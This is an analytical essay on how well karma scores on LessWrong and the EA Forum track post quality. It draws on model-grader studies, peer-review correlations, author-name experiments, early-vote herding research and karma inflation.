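The study is also circular as a test of karma. Botas judged the graders by how closely they agreed with karma, while calling karma a flawed stand-in for quality, so their agreement is not independent evidence that karma is accurate. The comparison would be stronger evidence if someone had first checked the graders against another standard. Botas suggested recruiting philosophers to mark the same posts.

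A shared bias, such as one toward long posts, could make karma agree with a model's quality grades. *Norms and features for the Forum* reports that the average EA Forum post has 1,235 words, while posts with at least 125 karma average 2,600. Longer posts may be better, or they may only look more serious. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that people who rated forecasters' written reasoning gave too much weight to its length, and that their ratings tracked forecast accuracy less consistently than measures extracted from the text. If karma correlated with length at 0.4, a model's grades correlated with length at 0.5, and karma and the grades had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.

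Models may also give higher grades to posts with a careful tone. One reader of the study noticed that a news update with job listings got particularly high marks for epistemic quality. In a separate comment on the risk of fitting graders too closely to karma, Botas argued that the grades do depend on what the prompt specifies, because quality grades correlated more with karma and controversy grades correlated more with the number of comments. That is some evidence that the models can distinguish a good post from a provocative one, but it doesn't show that they can tell whether a carefully worded argument is sound.

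Other research gives mixed evidence on how much tone affects judgments of quality. Joachim Baumann and colleagues had a program rewrite 60 conference papers, mostly changing the style and adding no new experiments, and AI reviewers gave the new versions higher scores. By contrast, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained on experts' ratings of critiques. The trained model still outperformed the untrained one after the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had learned more than a preference for a certain style. However, most of its improvement came from spotting poor critiques, many of them written by other models, which is easier than ranking good posts.

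Botas found that estimated author fame correlated somewhat more with the grades for quality than with the measures of engagement. Botas called this "perhaps reassuring", since it suggests that well-known authors stand out more for careful writing than for attracting attention.

But a grader may have recognised the author. Posts often mention their author's employer, earlier posts or research projects, and a model trained on much of the internet may identify a prominent writer from these clues. It may then grade the post generously for the same reasons a human reader would. Botas acknowledged that some texts probably reveal their authors. The correlation between the grades and karma was about the same for posts published before and after the models' training data ended, so the models probably hadn't memorised the scores. That check doesn't rule out bias towards famous authors, because a model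 that learned about an author from older posts can still recognise that author in new ones. The same kind of model produced both the fame estimates and the quality grades, so any general tendency to favour a post would raise both.

Rob Gordon used the study to build a writing assistant in which five AI reviewers assess drafts on qualities that had correlated with karma. The tool could weaken the link between karma and quality. If many authors revise their posts until they pass these reviews, high grades will become common among both good and bad posts.

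### Peer review as a benchmark

Karma's correlations look weak, but so do many of those for formal peer review. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compared reviewers' scores with later citations for 126 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found a rank correlation of 0.568. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) found only 0.193 among 15,002 accepted papers, and about 0.1 for papers at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference.

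| Measures compared | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Review scores and citations (Huang and Zhou) | 126 ICLR papers | 0.568 |
| The same, accepted papers only | 74 ICLR papers | 0.430 |
| Review scores and citations (Hoepner and colleagues) | 15,002 accepted papers | 0.193 |
| The same, NeurIPS 2023 only | 2,963 accepted papers | 0.103 |
| Karma and estimated impact (Grilo) | 8 prize-winning posts | about 0.44 |

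Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how the researchers chose papers. Huang and Zhou deliberately drew 30 papers from each score between 2 and 8 and added the few available at the extremes. Real submissions cluster near the middle, so their sample had far more very good and very bad papers than usual. This wider spread raises the correlation, the reverse of range restriction. If the scores had been half as spread out, the same calculation as for LessWrong's 2018 Review would give a correlation of about 0.33. Hoepner and colleagues used only papers that reviewers had already accepted, which narrows the range. They also combined papers from many fields, and a popular field attracts more citations whatever the quality of the work.

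Huang and Zhou also excluded papers, going from 232 to 126. They kept only those with at least one citation and a standard identifier, which favours work that other researchers had noticed. With 126 papers, the 95 percent interval for their correlation is about 0.44 to 0.68. They also mention a study of ICLR 2020 that found much lower correlations, 0.17 among accepted papers presented as posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. A correlation near 0.2 is therefore probably a better guide to how well review scores separate papers of similar standing.

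The correlations of 0.44 for karma and 0.193 for peer review don't show that karma does better, because Grilo's figure comes from eight posts and one person's guesses about impact, while the peer-review figures come from citations. Conference reviewers also submit their scores before most of the citations arrive, and the scores affect later attention mainly through the decision to accept or reject. On a forum, every vote can change how many people see a post. If karma were also compared with citations, this effect would raise its correlation even if voters were no better at judging quality.

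The benchmark does show how much experts disagree. In Huang and Zhou's data, one reviewer's score had a rank correlation of 0.445 with the average of the other reviewers' scores. Each paper had about four reviewers, and their average score was so noisy that even a perfect measure of what reviewers value would correlate with it at only about 0.8 across all submissions. Karma is unlikely to predict any panel's ratings much better than that, and a correlation of 0.4 with an expert panel would be respectable.

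### Expert reviews of forum posts

The most direct test would have experts rate a sample of forum posts without seeing the karma, and nobody seems to have run it. Not every LessWrong member thinks formal review would add much. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, a post that urges alignment researchers to write for academics, a former neuroscientist calls the forum's way of publishing far superior to a journal's because criticism arrives in the comments without a long wait. The commenter adds that experts discuss journal articles in private, whereas anyone can follow the discussion of a forum post. Public comments help readers, but they come from whoever chooses to comment, and a high-karma post attracts more of them.

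A few researchers have written reviews of posts that are closer to referee reports. Adam Shimi and colleagues reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, an Alignment Forum post about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo thought the reviewers had misdescribed part of his argument, and an organiser of LessWrong's Annual Review agreed. Because expert reviews can be mistaken, a test of karma against them would need at least two reviews of each post.

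The Unjournal commissions public reviews of research relevant to effective altruism. Its reviewers write a report, rate the work numerically and name the level of journal it deserves. Three experts reviewed its first paper, which compares the cost-effectiveness of emergency food sources with that of AI safety work. Two reviewers per paper is more typical, according to David Reinstein in *Unjournal data update*. If researchers also announced these papers on the EA Forum, an analyst could compare the ratings with the karma of the announcements. However, a short announcement may earn votes for good news or a familiar name, so a weak correlation wouldn't prove that voters misjudge research they have read.

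The Unjournal's ratings also offer a way to test model graders without using karma. Its *Grant Proposal* describes a pilot in which GPT-5.2 Pro rated 55 papers that each had at least two human reviews. The model's ratings correlated with the experts' at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the quality being rated. The results are preliminary, and the model might do worse on forum posts because most are less formal than these papers.

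## Whether well-known authors get more karma for equal work

Some members of both forums think that posts by well-known authors get extra votes. In a comment on *The Forum should consider anonymizing names*, Joseph Lemien (2022) recalled EA Forum posts by influential people that were good but not great. Within a few hours they had many more upvotes than an equally good post by a little-known author, though Lemien couldn't think of specific examples. In *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* (2021), the LessWrong member Czynski complains that big names are overrepresented on the front page and at the top of comment sections, and blames the extra weight given to votes from high-karma users.

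The usual reply is that prominent authors are prominent because they write well. A member of LessWrong's team answered Czynski with a list of people, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Evan Hubinger, who had arrived as unknowns and earned a reputation by writing excellent posts. The list is evidence that newcomers can rise, but it would omit any equally good writers who went unnoticed. Another member asked Czynski to name high-quality posts by little-known users that had strangely low scores, and nobody did. This is weak evidence too, since few people see posts that hardly anyone has voted for.

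The two sides also disagreed about which posts were good. Czynski cited a well-known member's essay on public relations as overpraised and poorly reasoned. The team member agreed that it wasn't especially rigorous but thought it deserved its votes for steering readers away from a damaging way of thinking. Arguments of this kind can't show whether the author's name added to the karma. Testing that would require showing readers the same text under different names, or under none.

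### How a name could add votes

A well-known name could lead more people to open a post, readers to judge it more kindly, and the author's friends to arrive early with votes worth many points. These effects could raise the post's readership, the share of readers who vote and the average points per vote. Karma is the product of these three numbers, so modest increases in each can add up to a large one. If a name brought 30 percent more readers, raised the share who vote by 20 percent and raised the average points per vote by 15 percent, the post would end with 79 percent more karma (1.3 × 1.2 × 1.15 ≈ 1.79).

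An EA Forum member who wanted a way to hide authors' names admitted to opening some posts only to see what a friend was doing, then upvoting them. Because the forums add up votes instead of averaging them, extra readers raise a post's karma even if they all judge it fairly. The same member guessed that readers are also less critical of people they like or have agreed with before, and more open to unusual proposals from them.

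Friends' votes matter most in a post's first hours. Five friends with 1,000 karma each can give a new post 30 points with strong votes, compared with 5 points from five newcomers casting ordinary votes. If the ranking formula uses the Hacker News values, a four-hour-old post with 30 karma ranks equally with a day-old post with about 420.

*Revisiting the karma system* repeats the standard defence of weighted voting, that vote weight grows so slowly with karma that concentration of voting power shouldn't be much of a concern. This is a fair answer for established users, whose strong votes differ by only a few points, but it is less convincing for an unknown author whose friends are all new to the site. A commenter on Czynski's post argued that users with high karma have better judgement, but even if they do, they can still be generous when voting on a friend's writing.

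### Voting with the name hidden

The experiment closest to forum voting ran for 89 weeks on a social news site similar to Reddit. Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023), in *Identity effects in social media*, randomly hid commenters' names from some viewers. For any comment, 5 percent of viewers could not see who had written it, according to an earlier note, *New Working Paper* (Taylor, 2014). The data cover nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 people, seen by more than 6,400 viewers. Because the names were hidden at random, the researchers could compare how people voted on the same comments with and without the names.

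Taylor and colleagues report that names accounted for between 28 and 61 percent of the variation in voting associated with how much a commenter had written, the commenter's reputation, and past votes between commenter and viewer. The figures for reputation illustrate this. Each number in the two middle columns is a slope, on the study's own scale, for how the chance of a vote changes as the commenter's reputation rises.

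| Type of vote | Slope, name hidden | Slope, name shown | Share of the slope due to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | 0.424 | 0.587 | 28% |
| Downvotes | −0.129 | −0.328 | 61% |

Commenters with better reputations received more upvotes even from viewers who could not see their names. Showing names strengthened this link, but 72 percent of it was present without them. Names mattered more for downvotes. Commenters with good reputations received fewer downvotes, and most of that difference disappeared when names were hidden.

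Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024) reran the analysis in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*. The whole statistical model explains only about 7 percent of the variance in upvotes and 4 percent in downvotes, so names can't explain anything close to half of all differences in how people voted, although the researchers at one point describe the 61 percent as a share of all those differences. For votes alone, they found a range of 26 to 60 percent, almost the same as the original. Their overall range of 15 to 60 percent is lower because it also includes replies.

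The model gives each commenter a separate baseline, which absorbs any lasting difference in how well people write, so 28 percent is also not the share of a well-known commenter's total lead that comes from their name. The slopes with names hidden may reflect more than quality, because the other 95 percent of viewers could see the names, and their votes may have affected which comments were prominent.

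Viewers also voted faster when they could see a commenter's name, which Taylor and colleagues take as a sign that people were using the name as a shortcut. Viewers tended to upvote commenters they had exchanged upvotes with before, and about 45 percent of this tendency depended on seeing the name. EA Forum members can't see who upvoted them, so they can't return votes in this way, though they can still favour people they know.

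The results probably apply better to comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum than to posts. People can read a short comment in a few seconds whoever wrote it, but they decide whether to open a post from little more than its title and author. The experiment therefore mostly measures how names affect judgement, and leaves out most of the extra readers a known name might bring.

### One paper under two names

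A field experiment in academic publishing measured both. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had written a finance paper together. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, had a journal editor invite 3,299 researchers to review the paper, naming only Smith, only Inoua or neither. (Smith and Inoua are also authors of the study.)

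| Name shown | Accepted the invitation | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65% | 10% |
| None | 30.7% | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 38.5% | 23% | 59% |

The acceptance rates count only researchers who answered the invitation. The recommendations come from 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so any name they saw was on the manuscript. A name in the invitation could have attracted a different kind of reviewer, and the recommendations would then have reflected who agreed to review as well as how they judged the paper.

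Smith's name raised the rate at which reviewers accepted the invitation to review by a quarter compared with no name, while Inoua's made no clear difference. The names had a much larger effect on reviewers' judgement of the paper. Smith's cut rejections by about 26 percentage points, and Inoua's added 17. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. They had read the paper closely enough to write a report, so close reading gives little protection against the influence of a name. They also had little reason to flatter Smith, who would not learn their identities.

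Huber and colleagues also found that people who agreed to review the paper after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were more lenient than those whose invitation named no author. The few forum users who open an unknown author's post could also be unusually sympathetic, in which case the author's obscurity would reduce the post's karma less than the table suggests.

The effect probably runs in the same direction on the forums, but its size may differ. The experiment used a single paper and compared a Nobel laureate with a researcher who had 42 citations, and few pairs of forum authors differ that much in fame. Reviewers also had to choose among four recommendations, so a modest change in how good the paper seemed could turn a rejection into a revision.

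Other research covers more authors but is less able to isolate the effect of the name. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences with a total of 21,535 articles. Newcomers accounted for a smaller share of the articles at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, after adjusting for each conference's size, age and reputation. But conferences choose their own review policy, and those that hide names may also welcome newcomers in other ways.

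*Trust me, I have a Ph.D* (Park, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) studied two Reddit science communities where users can display a verified degree beside their name. It matched each post by a user displaying a degree to similar posts by users without one. In r/science, which accepts only posts about recent peer-reviewed articles, posts by users with a doctorate scored 188 points higher on average, with a standard error of 43. In the less formal r/EverythingScience, the difference was 14 points, with a standard error of 6. The estimates for master's degrees and graduate students were too imprecise to distinguish from zero in either community.

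The matching controlled for each user's past karma and the topic, wording and readability of the post's title, but not for the quality of the linked article. Users with doctorates may simply choose more interesting articles. The average is also a poor guide to a typical post, because half of all posts in r/science scored 1 or less while the mean was 144. The study is weak evidence about LessWrong and the EA Forum, where the disputed advantage comes from being known to other members rather than from a badge.

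### Authors who changed their names

A forum author could test the effect directly by posting under both a real name and a pseudonym and comparing the scores. Nobody on LessWrong or the EA Forum seems to have published such a comparison. The closest is an account by an early LessWrong member who switched from a real name to a pseudonym. The member reported that while the pseudonym was new, readers more often misunderstood comments that the member considered about as good as later ones, and replied with more retorts and weaker reasons. This difference faded with time.

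The member admitted that they might have seen what they expected to see, and that they were still learning the site's customs at the time. They also doubted that obscurity could hold back a really strong post. Their example was Yvain, a pseudonymous writer whose burst of posts in LessWrong's first weeks seemed to be received as well as anything by Yudkowsky, the site's founder. The member described replies and general reception but gave no karma scores.

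A proper test would take a lot of writing. Suppose that a known name doubles a post's karma, and that an author's posts vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 percent level, the author would need this many posts under each name:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 1² ≈ 35

If the name added only 41 percent, or half a doubling, the author would need about 140 posts under each name. Long before then, the pseudonym would have its own reputation and some readers would have recognised the style. Openly anonymous posts could attract extra readers because they are anonymous, which would make the author's usual name look less valuable than it is. The EA Forum member who wanted to hide names tends to click on such posts to find out why they are anonymous.

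NickLaing (2023), in a comment on *Do Anglo EAs care less about the opinions of Non-Anglo EAs?*, suggested a way to avoid these problems. A team would rate posts without seeing the authors' names, then compare the karma of posts with similar ratings. The comparison would cover many authors, but it would only work if the raters judged well and didn't recognise the writers.

### When a name costs votes

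An author's identity can also lower a score. The outlier in the first Annual Review was *Affordance Widths*, a LessWrong post about why some people can get away with a wider range of behaviour than others. Voters marked it down heavily, reportedly because of who had written it. One reviewer wrote that people would ideally judge a post without considering its author, but thought that knowing the author might help readers understand this one. A member of LessWrong's team saw nothing wrong with voting against the post because of its author, and blamed the design of the voting system, since the Review had asked voters to combine every consideration in a single vote. Another reviewer thought the text itself dwelt too much on how awful it is to have little latitude, so the author's identity may not explain all the negative votes.

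The voting page left out authors' names, so voters who objected to the author must have already known who wrote the post or found out from the post itself. On a small forum, leaving a name off the voting page does little to keep the author anonymous if people have read the post before.

The post's karma was much higher than its Review result would suggest, so the author's identity seems to have affected the later Review more than the original karma. Cases like this also complicate any estimate of the average author effect, because if some well-known authors gain from their names and others lose, the average could be close to zero even if names matter a great deal.

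### How much an author's record predicts

Authors' names carry some information about quality, so readers have some reason to consider them when deciding what to read or upvote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowMe Paper Radar*, describe a tool that ranks new AI preprints partly by their authors' track records. To test the idea, they looked at 10,386 papers from September and October 2026 and counted those in roughly the top tenth of their month for early citations as hits. Of the 301 papers with an author the tool had confirmed was in its catalogue of established researchers, 22.6 percent were hits, compared with 11.5 percent of papers from the same month with similar numbers of authors but no such name.

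Early citations follow fame as well as merit, so Chen and colleagues ran further checks. When they counted only citations from other people at other institutions, known authors were still 1.83 times as likely to have a hit. Some papers had an author who shared a name with someone in the catalogue, but the tool couldn't confirm that they were the same person. Those papers did less well than the confirmed ones, at about 1.4 times the normal rate. If citing researchers reacted only to a familiar name, the two groups should have done about equally well. But researchers in a field often know which of two people with the same name wrote a paper, so this check doesn't rule out fame, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results don't fully separate merit from attention.

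Even if the whole difference reflects merit, a reader who chose papers by author name would miss most of the good work. Papers by known authors made up 2.9 percent of the total and 8.6 percent of the hits. More than three-quarters of the papers by known authors were not hits.

A ranking can turn this modest advantage into a large one. When Chen and colleagues ranked papers only by relevance to a topic, 8 percent of the top fifty had a known author, compared with 58 percent when they also used track records. For the September and October papers, adding track records raised the share of hits in the top tenth of the list by only 1.1 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.2 to 2.4). It also pushed out 27 percent of the hits by authors with no previous record that the topic-only ranking had found. The front page full of familiar names that Czynski describes could therefore come from voters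 who are right that known authors tend to be better but give this too much weight.

There is less evidence for forum posts. The link between estimated fame and language-model grades on the EA Forum may exist only because the model recognised the authors. In the results for 2024, at least one well-known author, Joe Carlsmith, did better with LessWrong's reviewers than with the original voters, and both groups could see his name.

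Extra karma for a well-known author isn't clearly a mistake when the author's identity matters to the post. A plan for the coming year is worth more to readers when it comes from the head of a large organisation than when a stranger writes the same words. One commenter on *The Forum should consider anonymizing names* pointed out that organisations use the EA Forum for fundraising, job advertisements and annual reports, whose authors can't be hidden anyway. Another said that names keep people accountable, because people find it easier to write harmful things anonymously.

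### Why more votes do not correct a shared bias

*[Meta] anonymous merit or public status*, a LessWrong post, gives arguments for and against showing authors' names. Names help readers choose quickly what to read, but they also bias judgement in favour of people with high status. Relying on names can therefore help each reader while making karma totals less accurate.

Suppose that readers score a post out of 100, giving a weight of 0.7 to their own reading and 0.3 to the author's record. A post that is really worth 50 settles at different scores depending on who wrote it:

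author with a record of 100: 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 = 65

author with a record of 20: 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41

More votes don't close the 24-point gap. If readers' individual mistakes have a standard deviation of 20 points, they add a typical error of 14 points to each score after the weighting. Averaging over 100 readers cuts that error to 1.4 points, and averaging over 10,000 cuts it to 0.14. But averaging doesn't reduce the influence of the author's record, which pushes every reader in the same direction, so the famous author's average settles on 65 as votes accumulate.

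Each of these readers may be behaving sensibly. One person's reading is fallible, and an author's past work is some guide to the quality of the next post. If the record gives the right expectation on average, a weight of 0.3 is the best choice for a single reader when the variance of reading mistakes is three-sevenths of the variance in quality among posts by authors with the same record. But somebody who could see 100 independent readings would hardly need the record at all. The variance of the average mistake would be 100 times smaller, and the best weight for the record would fall to:

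(3/7 ÷ 100) / (1 + 3/7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.004

The famous author's post would then score 50.2 and the other author's 49.9. Nobody can make this adjustment from a vote total, because each reader has already factored the author's record into their vote. Readers who want karma to be accurate would therefore do best to use the author's name when choosing what to open and ignore it when they vote.

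## How early votes and posting date shape the final score

Averaging many readers' opinions works best when readers form them separately. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, most readers come to a post after others have voted on it. Those votes affect where the post appears on the page, and readers can see the total before they vote. A post can therefore end with extra karma because its first votes or comments happened to be favourable (the early-vote effect).

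An early upvote brings a post more readers and raises its visible score. Some readers then vote in line with that score, perhaps without noticing. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) cites a survey in which Reddit users said social influence had little effect on their votes, contrary to what the surveyors expected.

### Two equal posts with unequal starts

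Suppose that two equally good posts start with 2 votes and 1 vote, and that each new vote goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. The start could be as trivial as one ordinary vote each, from an established user whose vote counts double and from a newcomer. The next vote goes to the first post with probability 2/3, which would give it 3 of the 4 votes. Otherwise it has 2 of the 4. Its expected share after that vote is:

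(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3

The same thing happens at every later step, so the first post's expected share stays at two thirds however many votes arrive. On average, one early vote gives it twice the final score of an equally good rival.

The first post's final share can vary widely around the average. In the long run, the chance that its share is below some value *x* is *x*². It therefore has a one in four chance of finishing behind the other post, and an 80 percent chance of getting between 32 and 95 percent of the votes. If both posts start with one vote, every final split is equally likely, so half the time one post ends with at least three times as many votes as the other. A one-vote lead matters much less once both posts have many votes. A post that leads by 20 votes to 19 has an expected share of only 51 percent.

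Real readers don't all follow the crowd. If people who ignore the current totals and choose between the two posts at random cast a tenth of the votes, the first post's expected share after 100 votes falls to about 62 percent. If they cast half, it falls to 53 percent and keeps drifting towards one half as more votes arrive. Members who vote to move a post towards the total they think it deserves would shrink the gap even faster.

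The model also lets voting continue forever, whereas the forums' ranking ends most voting within days. LessWrong's formula divides a post's karma by a power of its age. With the Hacker News values, a post nearly four hours old needs twice the karma of a two-hour-old post to rank equally, and a post just under 16 hours old needs twice the karma of a ten-hour-old one. Ranking by recency therefore limits runaway success, because a lead of one or two votes soon loses its value unless it attracts more votes. But it doesn't give every post a fair chance, because a post that starts badly has little time to recover.

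Hacker News weakens early leads further. *How ranking works* (2013) gives a fuller version of its formula:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Because of the exponent of 0.8, doubling the number of votes beyond the first raises the score by only 74 percent. LessWrong's published formula has no such exponent, so doubling karma doubles the score.

Both forums have tried to make their home pages rely less on posts from the last day or two. *Update on the home page algorithm* announced a trial of a "slower" EA Forum page, at first for a third of users, that shows people who visit less often more high-karma posts and fewer recent ones. This gives good posts more time to find readers, but it also keeps posts that got lucky early votes visible for longer. On LessWrong, a recommendation engine fills half of the default page, and it must take 50 percent of its choices from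 posts more than a year old and another 30 percent from posts between 30 days and a year old. However, according to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, people vote much less on older posts, so a post that was overlooked in its first week may find readers this way and still have low karma.

### Gwern's coin flips

*LW anchoring experiment*, by the pseudonymous researcher Gwern, seems to describe the only experiment on LessWrong itself. In February 2012 another member, Grognor, noticed that a surprising number of the site's top-scoring articles had a first comment that opened with "upvoted". Grognor thought a follow-up to one of them was excellent, but its first comment said "not upvoted" and its score was much lower. Grognor suspected that the comments were influencing voters. Someone else in the conversation replied that a post people like will attract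 both votes and approving comments, even if neither causes the other.

Choosing the comments at random can separate these explanations. Gwern opened a second account, Rhwawn, and wrote some genuine comments with it so that it would pass for an ordinary member's. After publishing a post, Gwern flipped a coin and had Rhwawn comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "very interesting" or "too heavy on math". Rhwawn did not vote on the post. Gwern asked eight other frequent authors to do the same with their own posts, and some agreed. Gwern planned to continue for a year but lost interest by September, with 17 posts in the sample. The table gives the posts' karma 30 days after publication.

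| First comment | Posts | Mean karma | Median karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Upvoted" | 8 | 44 | 35.5 |
| "Upvoted", without the most popular post | 7 | 33 | 22 |
| "Downvoted" | 9 | 21 | 19 |

The most popular post, by Yvain, had 120 karma, nearly twice as much as any other. Without it, the means still differ by 12 points but the medians by only 3. Gwern therefore used a rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, so one very high score can't decide the result. Among the 72 possible pairs of an "Upvoted" and a "Downvoted" post, the "Upvoted" post had more karma in 53, counting a tie as half. The p-value was 0.11, or 0.20 without Yvain's post, so a gap this large would not be very unusual if the comments had no effect.

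Gwern also fitted a Poisson model, a standard way of analysing counts, which gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ with Yvain's post and about 0.000002 without it. These p-values are too unreliable to use, because the model assumes that points arrive independently at a steady rate, which would make the variance of the scores about equal to their mean. The variance was 137 among the "Downvoted" posts, nearly 7 times the mean, and 1,286 among the "Upvoted" posts, 29 times the mean. Posts differ greatly in appeal, and votes bring more votes. The model in effect treats 539 points of karma as 539 separate pieces of evidence, although Gwern flipped the coin only 17 times. The usual correction is to widen the model's margin of error to match the observed scatter. This makes the margin about four times as wide and raises the p-values to roughly 0.06 and 0.13, much closer to those of the rank test.

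When karma was analyzed on a logarithmic scale, posts with a positive first comment had about 1.8 times as much karma as those with a negative one. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.9 to 3.7, so the comments may have had no effect or may have more than tripled the score. Gwern argued that the results are still some evidence of an effect, because with so few posts only an extremely large effect could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. That is a good reason not to treat this as a null result. But the small sample also means that 1.8 is probably too high if the true effect is modest, because a gap that large would then have been partly due to chance.

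The planted comments may not have worked as intended. In the discussion of Gwern's 2013 LessWrong post about the experiment, Vladimir Nesov objected that the stock reasons made the comments look "insane" rather than positive or negative. Readers voted the negative comments down to about −6 on average and left the positive ones near zero. Since LessWrong hid comments with very low scores, many later readers may never have seen the criticism. The experiment also had no control group of posts without a planted comment, so it can't show whether praise raised karma or criticism lowered it. At least one volunteer forgot to continue after the beginning.

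### Fake votes on larger sites

Experiments elsewhere had enough data to detect much smaller effects. For *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site a fake upvote or downvote. A fake upvote raised the likelihood of further positive ratings by 32 percent and the final rating by 25 percent on average. The size of the effect depended on the topic and on whether the viewer counted the commenter as a friend or an enemy. Because the site ordered comments by time rather than score, a fake vote couldn't move a comment to a better position, so it must have changed how people responded to the comment when they saw it.

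Fake downvotes had no lasting effect on the average because some people followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). Taylor also reports that the fake votes drew more people into voting, but the researchers found little sign that an upvote attracted only the more generous voters. Similar groups of people became more favourable, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

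Reddit is more like LessWrong and the EA Forum because it ranks posts by score. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), a program picked the newest post on Reddit every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014. It randomly gave each post an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour, and recorded the score four days later. Glenski and Weninger also report a similar experiment on comments, run over the same months. The changes in the table exclude the experimenters' own votes.

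| Study | Sample | Fake upvote | Fake downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | Comments on a news site | +25% | No lasting change |
| Glenski and colleagues | 93,019 Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger | 96,486 Reddit comments | No clear increase in the mean | −37% |

The studies show that one arbitrary vote can change a final score, but their results differ on which kind of vote matters. On the news site, readers' later votes offset a downvote. On Reddit, a downvote reduced a comment's final score by more than a third. Because the results differ this much between two sites with similar designs, we can't infer the size of the effect on LessWrong from either one.

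The average increase of 11 percent for Reddit posts is also a poor guide to the effect on a typical post. At least half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and a single fake upvote did not change the median. The gains were among the highest-scoring posts, and an upvoted post was 24.6 percent more likely than an untouched one to reach 2,000 points.

Glenski and colleagues found that votes cast an hour after publication had nearly as much effect as immediate votes, which they had expected to matter most. The first few minutes may therefore not be special. On the forums, a single ordinary vote probably matters less than it did on Reddit, because a post that will end with 50 karma soon collects other votes. Several strong votes at once could matter more, and known authors are more likely to get them from friends.

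### How far quality limits luck

A post on a real site has only one history, so nobody can rerun it to find out how lucky the post was. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts created several histories at once. They invited 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the band and song names. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

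The experiment measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without download counts, where people chose independently. Songs that did well in that group also did better on average in the eight worlds, but the same song's success could vary widely from one world to another. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The gap between popular and unpopular songs was also wider in all eight worlds than in the group without download counts.

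The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second version, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much as a forum puts high-karma posts first. Success was more unequal and less predictable in the second version. Showing a total and ranking by it therefore each seem to add luck to the outcome, and the forums do both.

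The best songs' share of downloads varied most from world to world, because whichever of them pulled ahead could gain a very large lead. If karma works the same way, it should separate good posts from bad ones fairly well but not rank the good ones reliably. That would fit the results of LessWrong's first Annual Review, where the relation between karma and review votes was unclear above about 150 points, though there are other possible explanations for this.

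*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up by Salganik and Watts with 12,207 participants, tested early luck more severely by showing people the songs' true popularity in reverse order. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted. Both experiments probably overstate the effect of early luck on forum posts in one respect, because readers can check an argument, while a song is a matter of taste. They may understate it in another, because people can listen to a fair number of 48 songs but can't read thousands of posts. The experiments also measured quality only by what listeners preferred when they couldn't see others' choices. Removing all early luck would therefore bring karma closer to readers' independent preferences, which may still differ from the worth of the research.

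### Karma inflation

A post's score also depends on the year it appeared. Typical scores have risen as the forums gained users and votes grew heavier, a trend members call karma inflation. Until late 2018, each vote on the EA Forum was worth one point. The new site, introduced in *What's Changing With the New Forum?*, added strong votes and gave more weight to votes from members with more karma. As far as one long-standing member knew, the Forum never adjusted the old votes, and comments from before the change often still show totals such as 13 karma from 13 votes.

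In 2021 another member averaged the karma of about 5,000 EA Forum posts by month of publication. The averages rose over the years, with a sharp jump around December 2018, and then levelled off. By that time there were many more posts to share the votes, with more than three times as many in 2020 as in 2018. To compare posts from different periods, the member used a simple correction:

adjusted karma = karma / mean karma of posts from the same month

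The adjusted score divides a post's karma by the average for its month, so a post with 10 karma from a month that averaged 5 and a post with 60 karma from a month that averaged 30 both score 2. A post from 2014 ranked first on the adjusted list and three from 2015 ranked just outside the top ten, but most of the top fifteen were still from 2020 and 2021.

The correction assumes that a post gets its votes around the time it appears. One author pointed out that their 2015 post had stayed at about 10 karma for most of its life and then drifted up to 59, because later posts had linked to it and the new votes were heavier. The post came second among those from 2015 on the adjusted list, though the author did not remember it attracting much interest at the time. Suppose that its month had 20 posts and averaged 5 karma while this one still had 10:

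adjusted score before the late votes: 10 / 5 = 2

new monthly mean: 5 + 49 / 20 = 7.45

adjusted score after the late votes: 59 / 7.45 ≈ 7.9

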